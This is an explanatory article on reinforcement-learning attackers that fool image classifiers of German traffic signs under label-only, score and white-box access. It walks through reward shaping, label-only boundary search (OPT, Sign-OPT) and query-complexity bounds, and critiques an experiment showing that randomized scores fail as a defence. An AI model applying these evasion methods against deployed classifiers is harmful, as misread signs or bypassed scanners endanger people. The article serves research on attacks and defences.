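# Reinforcement-learning attackers under different levels of model access

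## What an attacker can see, and how it learns from it

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning model to make the model get it wrong. The input may be a photograph, a program file or a piece of text, and the change is usually too slight for a person to notice. The attack leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of the worry is about safety, because a car that misreads a road sign can hurt people.

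An attacker can find an alteration that works by trial and error, making a change, checking what the model returns, and trying something else. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and an RL attacker uses it to learn which alterations to choose. How much the attacker can learn depends on what it can see of the victim model, the model under attack. It may see nothing, only a label, some or all of the model's confidence scores, or the model's complete internals.

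### Two ways to state the attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, y for its true label and δ for the change that the attacker adds. The victim model turns any input into a list of scores Z, one per label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, describe two standard objectives:

- Greatest loss within a distortion limit: maximise L(Z(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
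- Least distortion that changes the label: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to argmax Z(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here the loss L grows as the scores move away from the right answer, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The distortion ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest distortion the attacker allows. An attacker with a fixed limit on distortion maximizes the loss, while one mainly worried that a person will notice looks for the smallest change that still alters the label.

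Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 80" in place of "stop". This is much harder, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

### What comes back at each level of access

In *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024) attacked classifiers that sort 32-by-32-pixel colour images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Suppose an attacker darkens one spot on such an image of a stop sign. The table shows what the attacker receives before and after the change, with scores invented for illustration.

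| Access level | Original image | After darkening one spot |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing | Nothing |
| Label-only | "Stop" | "Stop" |
| Top-k (here k = 3) | Stop 0.91, no entry 0.04, yield 0.02 | Stop 0.84, no entry 0.09, yield 0.03 |
| Score | The same three scores and those of the other 40 classes | The same three scores and those of the other 40 classes |
| White-box | All 43 scores, plus weights, activations and gradients | All 43 scores, plus weights, activations and gradients |

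Without queries, the attacker gets no feedback before the real attempt. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone writing malware to get past a scanner they cannot query. Attackers in this position usually resort to a transfer attack. They build or download a surrogate model, find an alteration that fools it, and hope that the same alteration fools the victim model. Whether it does depends largely on how similar the two models are.

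A face-recognition service gives label-only access (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based" access) if it answers only "match" or "no match". In the table, the dark spot has lowered the model's confidence, but the label-only attacker can't see the drop.

Top-k access is common among commercial services, which often return scores for only a few likely labels. Suya and colleagues cite as examples Google's Cloud Vision, which draws on tens of thousands of labels, and Clarifai, whose models returned scores for at most 200 classes. Even when k = 1, the attacker sees a score along with the label, and a drop in that score shows that a change is helping.

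An attacker has score access when there are few enough classes for the service to list them all. An attacker can also have score access to a model that runs on their own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights but lets the attacker query the model any number of times.

With white-box access, the attacker can also see the model's internals, most importantly the gradient. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if the attacker slightly changed any one of the image's 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the distortion limit. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, from the documentation of the HEART model-testing library, treats white-box attacks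 as the worst case for the defender but notes that even they can fail.

Each level above label-only access includes all the information available at the level below it. An attacker who receives all 43 scores can use only the top score, or only the label, and so could in principle copy any attack designed for less access. Existing attacks do not always benefit from the extra information, and in one test by Suya and colleagues, an attack designed for top-1 scores mostly did worse than one that used only labels. A result at a given level therefore reflects both the information available and how well the attack uses it.

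### Why "black-box" does not fix a threat model

Researchers commonly call any access short of white-box "black-box". The HEART library documentation defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can submit inputs and observe the output, but it doesn't specify what the output contains. Bakos and colleagues reserve the term for label-only access, one of four output conditions they compare. Domico and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees scores, as do Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. Suya and colleagues' survey also applies it to attackers who cannot query the model at all. Two papers that report a "black-box" success rate may therefore have tested different kinds of attacker.

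A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. Suya and colleagues propose four axes for it:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the victim model before the final attempt. Even where this is possible, fees, rate limits or the wish to avoid suspicion may cap the number of queries.
- Granularity of feedback: label-only, top-k or all scores.
- Quality of the attacker's own data: whether it overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data on which the victim model trained.
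- Quantity of that data: whether there is enough to train a model that helps with the attack.

An attacker who has downloaded the public German traffic-sign dataset is at the favourable end of both data axes, overlap and quantity. One with a dozen phone pictures of French road signs has only partial overlap and too little data, even if both attackers receive identical scores from the victim model. The survey treats ready-made models as a further complication, because an attacker who downloads a model trained on similar data benefits from that data without having it.

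One of the survey's experiments shows how much an attacker's resources can matter beyond feedback from the victim model. Square Attack, a widely used method for attackers with score access, tries random coloured squares on the image and keeps those that raise the loss. It succeeded on every image, with an average of 2,317 queries. A later method, ODS-RGF, averaged only 1,242 queries and had a success rate of 97.7%, but it also used surrogate models. Suya and colleagues then added surrogate models to Square Attack. They first tried alterations prepared on four of these models, and ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed. Success stayed at 100% and the average fell to 117 queries. The feedback from the victim model was the same throughout, so the apparent superiority of ODS-RGF had come from its surrogate models.

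Research also covers the axes very unevenly. The survey found only one attack designed for top-k access, and hardly any work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim model's, although it describes that case as the most realistic.

### Reinforcement learning on one traffic sign

At each step in reinforcement learning, a learner observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode by learning a policy, which is a rule for picking the next action from what it observes.

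Bakos and colleagues' attacker illustrates these terms for the stop sign. The state consists of the original image, the current altered image, the difference between the two, the true class, the number of steps taken and any confidence scores the access level allows. An action sets one pixel to one of eight intensities, so there are 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 possible actions at every step. After each action, the attacker submits the altered image to the victim model, using one query. An episode is one attack on one image, and it ends when the label changes or the attacker has used all 32 of its allowed changes, about 3% of the pixels.

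Each action subtracts one point from the attacker's score. Fooling the model adds ten, and reaching the limit without success subtracts ten. An attack that succeeds with its seventh change totals 3 points, and one that fails totals −42, so the scoring favours attacks that succeed quickly. The policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. Its choices are more or less random at first, and training makes it more likely to choose changes that have led to higher scores on other signs.

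An attacker that sees scores can use a more informative reward. Domico and colleagues compute a margin, the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels (with a floor of zero), and reward each step by how far the margin falls. In the table's invented numbers, the margin drops from 0.91 − 0.04 = 0.87 to 0.84 − 0.09 = 0.75, so darkening the spot earns a reward of 0.12 even though the model still labels the sign "stop". For the least-distortion objective, the reward is the fall in the margin multiplied by a weight c, minus any growth in distortion. A larger c favours fooling the model over keeping the change small. In both versions the attacker keeps a change only if it improves the objective, but a rejected change still uses a query. The level of access can therefore affect both what the state contains and what the reward can measure.

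Both teams train their attackers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The attacker runs its current policy and records what happens. It then goes over that record several times, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Repeated passes over the same record can change the policy too much, so PPO limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective. With a typical setting, raising the probability by more than a fifth brings no further improvement. If the policy darkened a certain pixel 10% of the time and this went well, there would be no benefit in going past 12% before the attacker gathers new experience. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of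 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

### Starting afresh or building on experience

Square Attack carries over no information from one image to the next, whereas a trained RL attacker starts each attack with a policy learned from thousands of earlier ones. Domico and colleagues built their attack around this difference. They trained a policy on one set of images, froze it, and applied it to images outside that set, where it did about as well as on the training images.

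Krone and colleagues, however, train a new policy for each image, so their attacker carries no experience over from one image to the next. The attack stops as soon as an alteration succeeds. A small second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward of an alteration from those already tried. The policy can then practise against the critic, with 120 updates for every query to the victim model. Krone and colleagues argue that a separate training phase departs from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to alter each image independently with as few queries as possible. That is a fair point when an attacker has only one image to get past a model, but a policy that improves with use may be worth training when there are thousands.

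### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds. Researchers normally attempt only images that the victim model already classifies correctly, since the rest would count as successes without any attack. Bakos and colleagues report a "lifetime" success rate over all training episodes. This includes early episodes, when the attacker has learned little, so it can understate how well the attacker performs by the end of training.

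Attacks are usually compared by the number of queries they use per success. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) compares its attacker with others by the average number of queries needed to cause a misclassification. This figure normally excludes failed attempts, which makes a method that gives up on difficult images look more efficient than it is. The choice between average and median also affects the comparison. Against one image classifier, Krone and colleagues' attack had a lower median than Square Attack (79 queries against 102) but a higher average (311 against 204), because it needed a very large number of queries on a few images. The success rates were 100% for Krone and colleagues' attack and 99.9% for Square Attack.

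Measured distortion depends on the choice of norm. Krone and colleagues limit the change to any single colour value to 8/255 on small images. Domico and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) to 0.5 for their greatest-loss attack. Bakos and colleagues count altered pixels. These limits are not directly comparable. For example, shifting all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times Domico and colleagues' limit. A looser limit also makes success easier, so a success rate means little unless the distortion is reported with it.

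An attacker also uses computing time, and Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for it. One of the transfer attacks they tested succeeded less than 20% of the time after the customary number of steps, and close to 80% of the time when they ran it for longer. The extra steps involved no queries to the victim model.

Queries per success for a finished policy excludes the queries used in training, so those need a separate count. Domico and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes. The median successful episode took 1,279 queries over the first hundred episodes and 831 over the last hundred, which suggests a training total of very roughly four to six million queries. In their greatest-loss version, the trained policy then needed a median of 554 queries per success, against 1,001 for an untrained one. The attacker would have to alter around ten thousand more images, saving about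 450 queries on each, to offset the queries used in training. This estimate is too high for an attacker who wanted to alter the training images anyway, since most of those episodes also ended in success.

Domico and colleagues expect a real attacker to train discreetly, either by querying the victim model slowly over a long period or by practising on a surrogate. An attacker who queries slowly still pays whatever the service charges, and each query leaves a trace that a defender could find. Practising on a surrogate requires computing time and suitable data, but the victim model's operator sees nothing until the attack begins.

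## Theory: what each kind of output adds to the attacker's learning problem

An RL attacker can use the victim model's output in four ways. It can include the output in what the policy observes before picking an action, compute the reward from it, use it to decide whether to keep or undo a change, or use it to identify promising actions directly.

| Where the output enters | Label-only access | Score access | White-box access |
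|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The current label | All confidence scores | Scores, activations and gradients |
| Reward | Success or failure | The fall in confidence after each change | The same, without a query |
| Keeping or undoing a change | No comparison while the label stays the same | Keep the change if confidence falls | The same, without a query |
| Choice of actions | No direct guidance | Small test changes, one query each | A gradient that ranks all small changes at once |

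With label-only access, the attacker loses the scores in its observation, the graded part of its reward, and the usual basis for undoing a change. It still knows when it has succeeded, and it can measure distortion without the victim model. Once it has an image that the model gets wrong, it can use the keep-or-undo rule again, shrinking the change step by step and keeping each reduction that leaves the wrong label in place.

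The levels of access differ mainly in how much computation and how many queries the attacker needs to choose its actions. On a traffic-sign image with 3,072 colour values, a white-box attacker computes the whole gradient in one pass. An attacker with score access can estimate it by changing each value slightly in turn and comparing the scores, which takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. With label-only access, the same queries would normally all return the same label, "stop". *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss in this setting as a step function that is flat almost everywhere, so small changes to the image don't show the attacker which direction to move in.

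Attackers with the same access level may use the model's output for different purposes. Bakos and colleagues' attacker uses the scores only as observations, whereas Domico and colleagues' attacker uses them to compute its reward and to decide whether to keep or undo a change. A comparison of access levels may therefore give different results for the two attackers.

### The same attack under two rewards

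Suppose the attacker makes three changes to a stop sign. The model's confidence in "stop" starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, at which point another label overtakes it. With score access, the attacker can reward each change by the drop in the natural logarithm of the confidence:

- ln(0.98/0.80) = 0.203
- ln(0.80/0.55) = 0.375
- ln(0.55/0.30) = 0.606

The total is ln(0.98/0.30) = 1.184 because the intermediate values cancel. With label-only access and a reward only for success, the same three changes receive rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

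The learner can still learn from rewards of 0, 0 and 1. PPO credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so all three changes become more likely. But a useless change made in the same episode would also become more likely, and if the attacker had run out of changes at 0.55, the two helpful ones would have earned nothing. The learner can tell helpful changes from useless ones only by averaging over many episodes. When the reward is the drop in log-confidence, a single episode shows which changes helped on that image.

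### When an extra reward leaves the goal unchanged

Adding rewards for intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

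An attacker could make the same mistake by rewarding every fall in confidence and ignoring every rise. The policy could then repeatedly darken and restore a spot, earning 0.203 each time it darkens it. Over 32 changes, it would earn 16 × 0.203 = 3.25, more than the 2.18, including a success reward of 1, that it would earn by fooling the model in three steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

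F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, add that no other form of extra reward offers this guarantee unless the designer knows how the environment behaves and assigns rewards.

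For the attacker, Φ can be minus the logarithm of the confidence in the true label. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the drop in log-confidence, so darkening the spot adds 0.203 and restoring it adds −0.203. Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, this sum depends only on the starting image, so the extra rewards don't change the ranking of policies.

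The stop-sign total of 1.184 violates the condition on the end potential because it depends on how far the confidence has fallen when the episode ends. The attacker therefore earns a bonus for lowering the confidence further than success requires. Suppose one policy fools the model on every image and leaves the confidence at 0.45, while another succeeds on 90% of images, lowering the confidence to 0.10, and has no effect on the rest. If the reward is 1 for success plus the drop in log-confidence, the first policy averages 1.78 and the second 2.95, so training would favour the policy that succeeds less often.

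Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, successful or not, corrects this. The last change on the stop sign now receives an extra reward of 0 − 0.598 = −0.598 instead of 0.606. With the success reward included, the three changes earn 0.203, 0.375 and 0.402, for a total of 0.980. The two imaginary policies average 0.98 and 0.88, in line with their success rates.

### Whether shaping speeds up learning

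The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly a learner finds one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward. The learner therefore starts with better estimates if the potential is good, but has errors to correct if it is misleading.

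In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the choice of potential affected how well a PPO agent learned to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. A potential based on the shortest safe route made learning faster than the success reward alone. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and more than twice as many early attempts ended in the lava. In 20 runs with a bonus for progress and no penalty for moving back, no agent learned the task.

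Results elsewhere depend just as much on the setting. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that particular choices of shaping reduce the experience a learner needs. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the shaped rewards were easier to tune.

Confidence, like straight-line distance, may be a poor guide to how far the attacker still has to go. It measures how the model rates the current image, not how many more changes the attacker needs. An attacker limited to changing 32 pixels could lower the confidence quickly at first and then find that no permitted change flips the label. Confidence still seems likely to help in most attacks, since it usually has to fall before the label can change.

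The potential can be any fixed function of the state, so it need not come from the victim model. A label-only attacker could use a surrogate model's confidence as the potential. This would probably speed up learning if the surrogate resembled the victim model, and the best policy would stay the same even if it did not.

### Where the guarantee stops

Many attackers use confidence in ways that the theorem does not cover. Domico and colleagues' margin reward, for instance, has no separate term for changing the label. Suppose every image starts with a margin of 0.87. A policy that lowers the margin to 0.40 on every image never fools the model but earns 0.47 per episode. A policy that fools the model on half the images and has no effect on the rest earns an average of only 0.435. Lowering the margin and fooling the model usually go together in practice, but the reward does not guarantee it. Setting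 the end potential to zero would not fix this, because without a success reward every policy would then earn the same total.

The theorem does not cover attackers that use scores to decide which changes to keep, because it compares two rewards in the same environment, where each action has the same consequences. Suppose a change raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. An attacker with score access undoes it and continues from 0.80, while a label-only attacker continues from 0.85. The two now face different decision problems, so their success rates may differ even after unlimited training. The label-only attacker can sometimes do better. If two changes each raise the confidence separately but flip the label together, an attacker that undoes every unhelpful change will reject the first and never find the pair.

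If the victim model always gives the same scores for the same image, a policy that sees only the image could in principle learn to predict them, but it would have to learn a good deal about the victim model. Including the scores in the observation removes that need, which should mainly help the policy learn faster and handle new images better.

The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). A potential based on the model's confidence stays fixed until the service updates the model.

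Finally, real attackers have a limited number of queries, and a learner may need far more than that to reach an optimal policy. Two attackers with the same optimal policy can have very different success rates after 10,000 queries. PPO also does not always find the optimum. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even with the shortest-route potential.

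### How much one answer can tell the attacker

Information theory limits how much the attacker can learn from each query. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A label from 43 traffic-sign classes carries at most log₂ 43 ≈ 5.4 bits, and it carries that much only if all 43 classes are equally likely.

An attacker who alters a stop sign is nowhere near that limit, because almost every answer is "stop". If an altered image fools the model with probability p, learning whether it did so yields on average

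H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.08 bits, so the attacker needs at least 12 queries to gather one bit. Knowing which wrong label came back adds at most 0.01 × log₂ 42 ≈ 0.05 bits per query. Each answer carries more information as the policy improves, up to one bit when half the attempts succeed, so label-only learning should be slowest at the start.

The limit is higher for scores. A single score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. If a service returns all 43 scores, together they can carry much more. These are upper limits, and not every bit helps the attacker. For example, a change in the "yield" score may not help the attacker get a stop sign classified as "no entry".

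The formula also suggests that a label-only attacker can learn more from each query by choosing queries whose two possible outcomes are about equally likely, because each answer then yields nearly a full bit. Such queries lie near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes.

### Turning labels into distances

Cheng, Le and colleagues built an attack on this idea. Instead of asking how confident the model is, they ask how far the attacker must go in a given direction before the label changes. For an original image x with label y and a direction θ, they define

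g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model gives x + λθ/‖θ‖ a label other than y.

A small change in direction usually changes this distance only slightly, so g is continuous even though the label changes abruptly. The attacker searches for the direction with the smallest g, which gives the least distortion that changes the label.

To measure g, the attacker moves outwards in steps until the label changes, which places the boundary between the last two points. It then queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary and repeats. Ten halvings divide the interval by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so if the boundary lies between 3 and 4 units from the original image, ten more queries locate it to within 0.001.

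The attacker can now estimate slopes. It tilts the direction slightly at random, measures the distance again and notes whether the boundary is closer or farther. Cheng, Le and colleagues average 20 such measurements, and the attacker then turns towards the directions where the boundary is nearest. At ten halvings per measurement, one estimate takes about 200 queries.

They also prove that if the slope of g changes smoothly, an attack on an input with d values needs at most on the order of d/δ² steps to reach a point where the slope is no greater than about δ. At such a point, no small turn improves the attack by much, although a much better direction may exist elsewhere. Real networks may not satisfy the smoothness condition.

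Cheng and colleagues attacked 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and reached an average distortion of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries per image. Their reference white-box attack reached 1.94. Their own method also worked against models made of decision trees, which have no gradient, so gradient-based attacks fail on them even with full access.

*SIGN-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses only one query to test each direction. It tilts the direction and submits an image at the distance where the boundary lay before. If the model still outputs "stop", the boundary is now farther away, and if the label is wrong, the boundary is closer. The query gives the sign of the slope but not its size, and 200 queries cover 200 directions, compared with about 20 for the earlier method.

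On the same kind of ImageNet model, this attack reduced the distortion to 2.99 with 30,000 queries per image, compared with 16.77 for the earlier method. With 160,000 queries it reached 1.21, lower than the 1.51 of the white-box attack in that comparison. An attacker who sees only labels therefore does not necessarily end up with larger distortions than a white-box attacker if queries are plentiful. The white-box attack is only one method, though, so the result does not show that labels are as informative as gradients.

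The convergence proof for Sign-OPT is weaker than this performance might suggest. It assumes that g is smooth, that its slope stays below a fixed limit and that the errors in the estimates are symmetric around a single peak. The remaining slope is then on the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q

after T steps with Q queries per estimate. Taking more steps shrinks only the first term. With d = 3,072 and Q = 200, d/√Q is about 217, and since the proof leaves the constants open, the formula gives no useful forecast for an attack of that size.

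Neither method uses reinforcement learning, and both start over on each image. An RL attacker could take the fall in g as its reward and keep only the changes of direction that reduce g. That would restore a graded reward and a keep-or-undo rule under label-only access, but each step would need one or more extra queries. The approach would not suit Bakos and colleagues' attacker, which sets single pixels to one of eight intensities and so has no continuous direction to search along.

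### How many queries an attacker must make

While the constructions above show what is enough for an attack, *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) looks for the minimum number of queries any attacker needs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made in training. It asks yes/no questions about the predicted label in a two-class problem. After its last query, it must commit to a rule for altering every future input, much as an RL attacker freezes its policy.

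Query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow. The attacker must do this for at least 99% of possible training sets.

Their general lower bound comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. There are at most 2^q sequences of q yes/no answers, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. If each rule works on only a small share s of the models that training might have produced, the attacker needs at least log₂(0.99/s) questions, which is about 20 when s is one in a million. A model is therefore harder to attack when its decision boundary depends heavily on the particular training set.

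The same counting argument applies to other kinds of output. With 43 possible labels per answer, q queries distinguish at most 43^q cases, so the lower bound on queries shrinks by a factor of 5.4. If the output is a score of unlimited precision, a single answer could in principle distinguish any number of cases, so the argument gives no useful bound.

Głuch and Urbanke apply their bound to two simple cases:

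- **Nearest neighbour on two parallel lines.** This classifier copies the label of the closest training example. They prove that the required number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, for an attacker who must come within a fixed fraction of the best possible result. They conjecture that something similar holds in higher dimensions.
- **A small neural network on two concentric spheres.** They prove a bound proportional to the dimension d for a simplified model of the network's errors. That the real network is at least as hard to attack is a conjecture.

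The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the algorithm used to train the classifier. For the two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attacker could locate a linear classifier's boundary with two binary searches, no matter how many examples the classifier was trained on.

These lower bounds also apply to an RL attacker facing the same task, because it has less knowledge and computing power than the attacker in the proofs. Practical attackers may need far more than these minimums. The proofs don't cover the deep networks used in most experiments, or attackers who need to fool the model on only one image.

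### What experiments should find

In theory, having less information should mainly slow an attacker's learning. If an attacker uses scores only in a properly shaped reward, the best policies are the same with or without them, so a gap in success rate should open early in training and narrow later. A persistent gap would suggest another cause, such as a keep-or-undo rule that only one attacker can use, or a policy that has settled on a poor strategy.

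When successes are very rare, slow learning can look like failure. If an untrained label-only attacker succeeds in 1% of episodes, it can expect about 50 successes in 5,000 episodes, the number Domico and colleagues used for training. If its success rate is one in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that it will have no successes to learn from in those 5,000 episodes. An attacker with score access would receive useful rewards from the first change onwards. To distinguish slower learning from a lower final success rate, an experiment has to report success rates throughout training and continue until they level off.

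## A controlled experiment: one attacker, four kinds of output

Training the same RL attacker several times, changing only the model output it receives, is a direct way to measure how much that output helps. Bakos and colleagues did this with their traffic-sign attacker. They used three common image classifiers as victim models, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, and gave the attacker one of four kinds of output from each. They kept its 8,192 possible actions, its limit of 32 changes and its reward the same throughout.

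### Four versions of one answer

Suppose again that the attacker has darkened one spot on a stop sign. With invented scores, the policy would see the following:

| Condition | What the policy sees of the output |
|---|---|
| Label-only | "Stop" |
| Label and its score | Stop 0.84 |
| Label and its score, other scores randomized | Stop 0.84, no entry 0.002, yield 0.007 and 40 more random scores |
| All true scores | Stop 0.84, no entry 0.09, yield 0.03 and the other 40 true scores |

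The third condition represents a defence in which the service returns what looks like a full list of scores, but only the predicted label's score is genuine. The others come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of positive numbers that add up to one. If "stop" has a score of 0.84, the defender can draw a list of 42 such numbers and multiply each by the remaining 0.16. In the simplest version, every way of dividing the 0.16 is equally likely, so each of the other classes gets 0.16/42 ≈ 0.004 on average, whatever its true score.

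Repeating the query doesn't help the attacker recover the true score for "no entry", because the random score doesn't depend on it. But the attacker still has the exact score for "stop", which shows whether the model is losing confidence. The attacker could generate the random scores without the service, so the randomized list contains no more information about the victim model than the single score does.

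Under label-only access, the label stays the same until the episode ends in success, so the policy gets no new information from it before then. This attacker learns about the victim model only through the reward.

### A reward that ignores the scores

The attacker's reward depends only on how many changes it makes and whether it fools the model. Even an attack that succeeds on its last allowed change scores −22 points, compared with −42 for a failure.

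All four attackers get the same reward for the same changes, and the policy can use the scores only to choose which pixel to change next. The experiment therefore varies only what the attacker observes. It uses no reward shaping and no rule for undoing unhelpful changes. Bakos and colleagues suggest a reward based on confidence as future work.

### Success over the whole of training

The attacker did well against all three classifiers:

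| | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime success rate, about | 74% | 83% | 73% |
| Pixels changed per success | 9.1 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Queries per success, including failed attempts | 20 | 13 | 20 |

The last row can be calculated from the other two, since every change uses one query and every failed attempt uses 32. Against ResNet18, for example, the attacker failed 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35 times per success, which adds about 11 queries to the 9.1 for the success itself. These figures include the queries used for learning, because the lifetime rate covers all of training. Other attackers need hundreds of queries, but many of them must keep every change faint, whereas this attacker may change a pixel drastically.

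Attackers with more information were ahead early in training. By the end, the lifetime success rates of the four conditions were within 1–2 percentage points of each other on every classifier. The choice of classifier mattered far more than the kind of output, making a difference of about ten points.

A lifetime rate responds slowly to recent changes, which makes the convergence more convincing. If the label-only attacker trails by 10 points for the first tenth of its episodes and then catches up, its lifetime rate ends 1 point behind, rather than the 10 points it would trail by if it never caught up. The small final differences therefore mean that attackers with less information had nearly caught up with the others, or had even overtaken them. This pattern is expected if scores mainly help the policy learn faster.

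Averages over 43 classes can still hide large differences on individual signs. A gap of 30 points on one class moves the average by only 0.7 points.

### Which output won on which signs

Bakos and colleagues therefore also compared the conditions class by class. They counted a condition as best for the attacker if its lifetime success rate was at least 1 point higher than every other condition's.

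| Best condition for the attacker | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true scores | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Label-only | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Other scores randomized | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Label and its score, or no clear best | 22 | 31 | 26 |

The full list of scores was most often the best on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but on DenseNet121 label-only access was best for ten classes and the full list for only one. Bakos and colleagues take this as evidence that extra information does not always help an attacker. That is plausible for an attacker with limited training, because a policy that receives 43 scores first has to learn which ones to ignore.

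The counts are a poor guide for a defender, though, because they leave out the size of each win and loss. One kind of output could give the attacker the most wins, all by small margins, but help so much less on the other signs that it would still be the safest choice overall.

The "no clear best" category has a similar problem. Bakos and colleagues describe it as containing classes where all four rates are within 1 point of each other, but their rule also includes classes where only two conditions nearly tie for the highest rate. A class with success rates of 80%, 79.5%, 60% and 60% would fall into this category, even though the choice of output changes the success rate by up to 20 points.

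### The sign on which random scores helped

Most surprisingly, randomizing MobileNetV2's scores, a defence meant to confuse the attacker, appeared to help it on classes 35, 38, 39 and 41, where it did better than in any other condition. On class 39, its success rate was up to 30 points higher than with label-only access and about 16–17 points higher than in the other two conditions.

Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise created an "adversarial training loop". Adversarial training normally means training a classifier on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Here the victim model doesn't change, so any such loop would have to make the attacker stronger. Bakos and colleagues propose that the attacker used the randomness as extra information, especially on visually noisy signs, where the boundaries between classes are less distinct.

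The random scores don't depend on the victim model, so they can't have given the attacker any information about it. If they helped, they must have changed how the policy learned. Random inputs can stop a neural network from relying too heavily on a few details, and they can also lead a policy to try more varied actions. Either effect might have helped on class 39, but the experiment doesn't test for either. One test would be to give the label-only attacker random numbers as well. If noise helps learning, that attacker should improve.

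The 30-point figure also overstates what the noise could have contributed. The attacker that saw only the label and its score was about 13–14 points ahead of the label-only attacker, and the attacker that saw the same score plus noise was ahead by only another 16–17 points.

The explanation based on noisy images doesn't fully fit the results on the other classifiers. If the images were the main cause, the same signs should stand out on every model. But on ResNet18, the largest benefit from randomized scores was about 5 points, on class 37, which is not one of the four MobileNetV2 classes. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may also depend on the model, and suggest that smaller models are more susceptible. They describe the effect as strongest in MobileNetV2, weaker in DenseNet121 and weakest in ResNet18, the largest model. In their own results, however, the effect was stronger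 in ResNet18, where randomized scores won two classes by about 5 and 1.5 points, than in DenseNet121, where they won one by about 1.5.

### How much could be luck

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a policy's initial weights and the first actions it tries. Bakos and colleagues report only one seed setting, so readers can't tell how much the success rates would vary between runs. They compare four conditions on each of 43 classes for three classifiers, making 129 comparisons, and apply no significance test to the 1-point threshold.

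Luck alone could produce many winners under this rule. If all four conditions were equally good and each success rate varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would lead by at least 1 point in about 56% of classes. That is about 24 of the 43 classes, and ResNet18 had a winner in 23.

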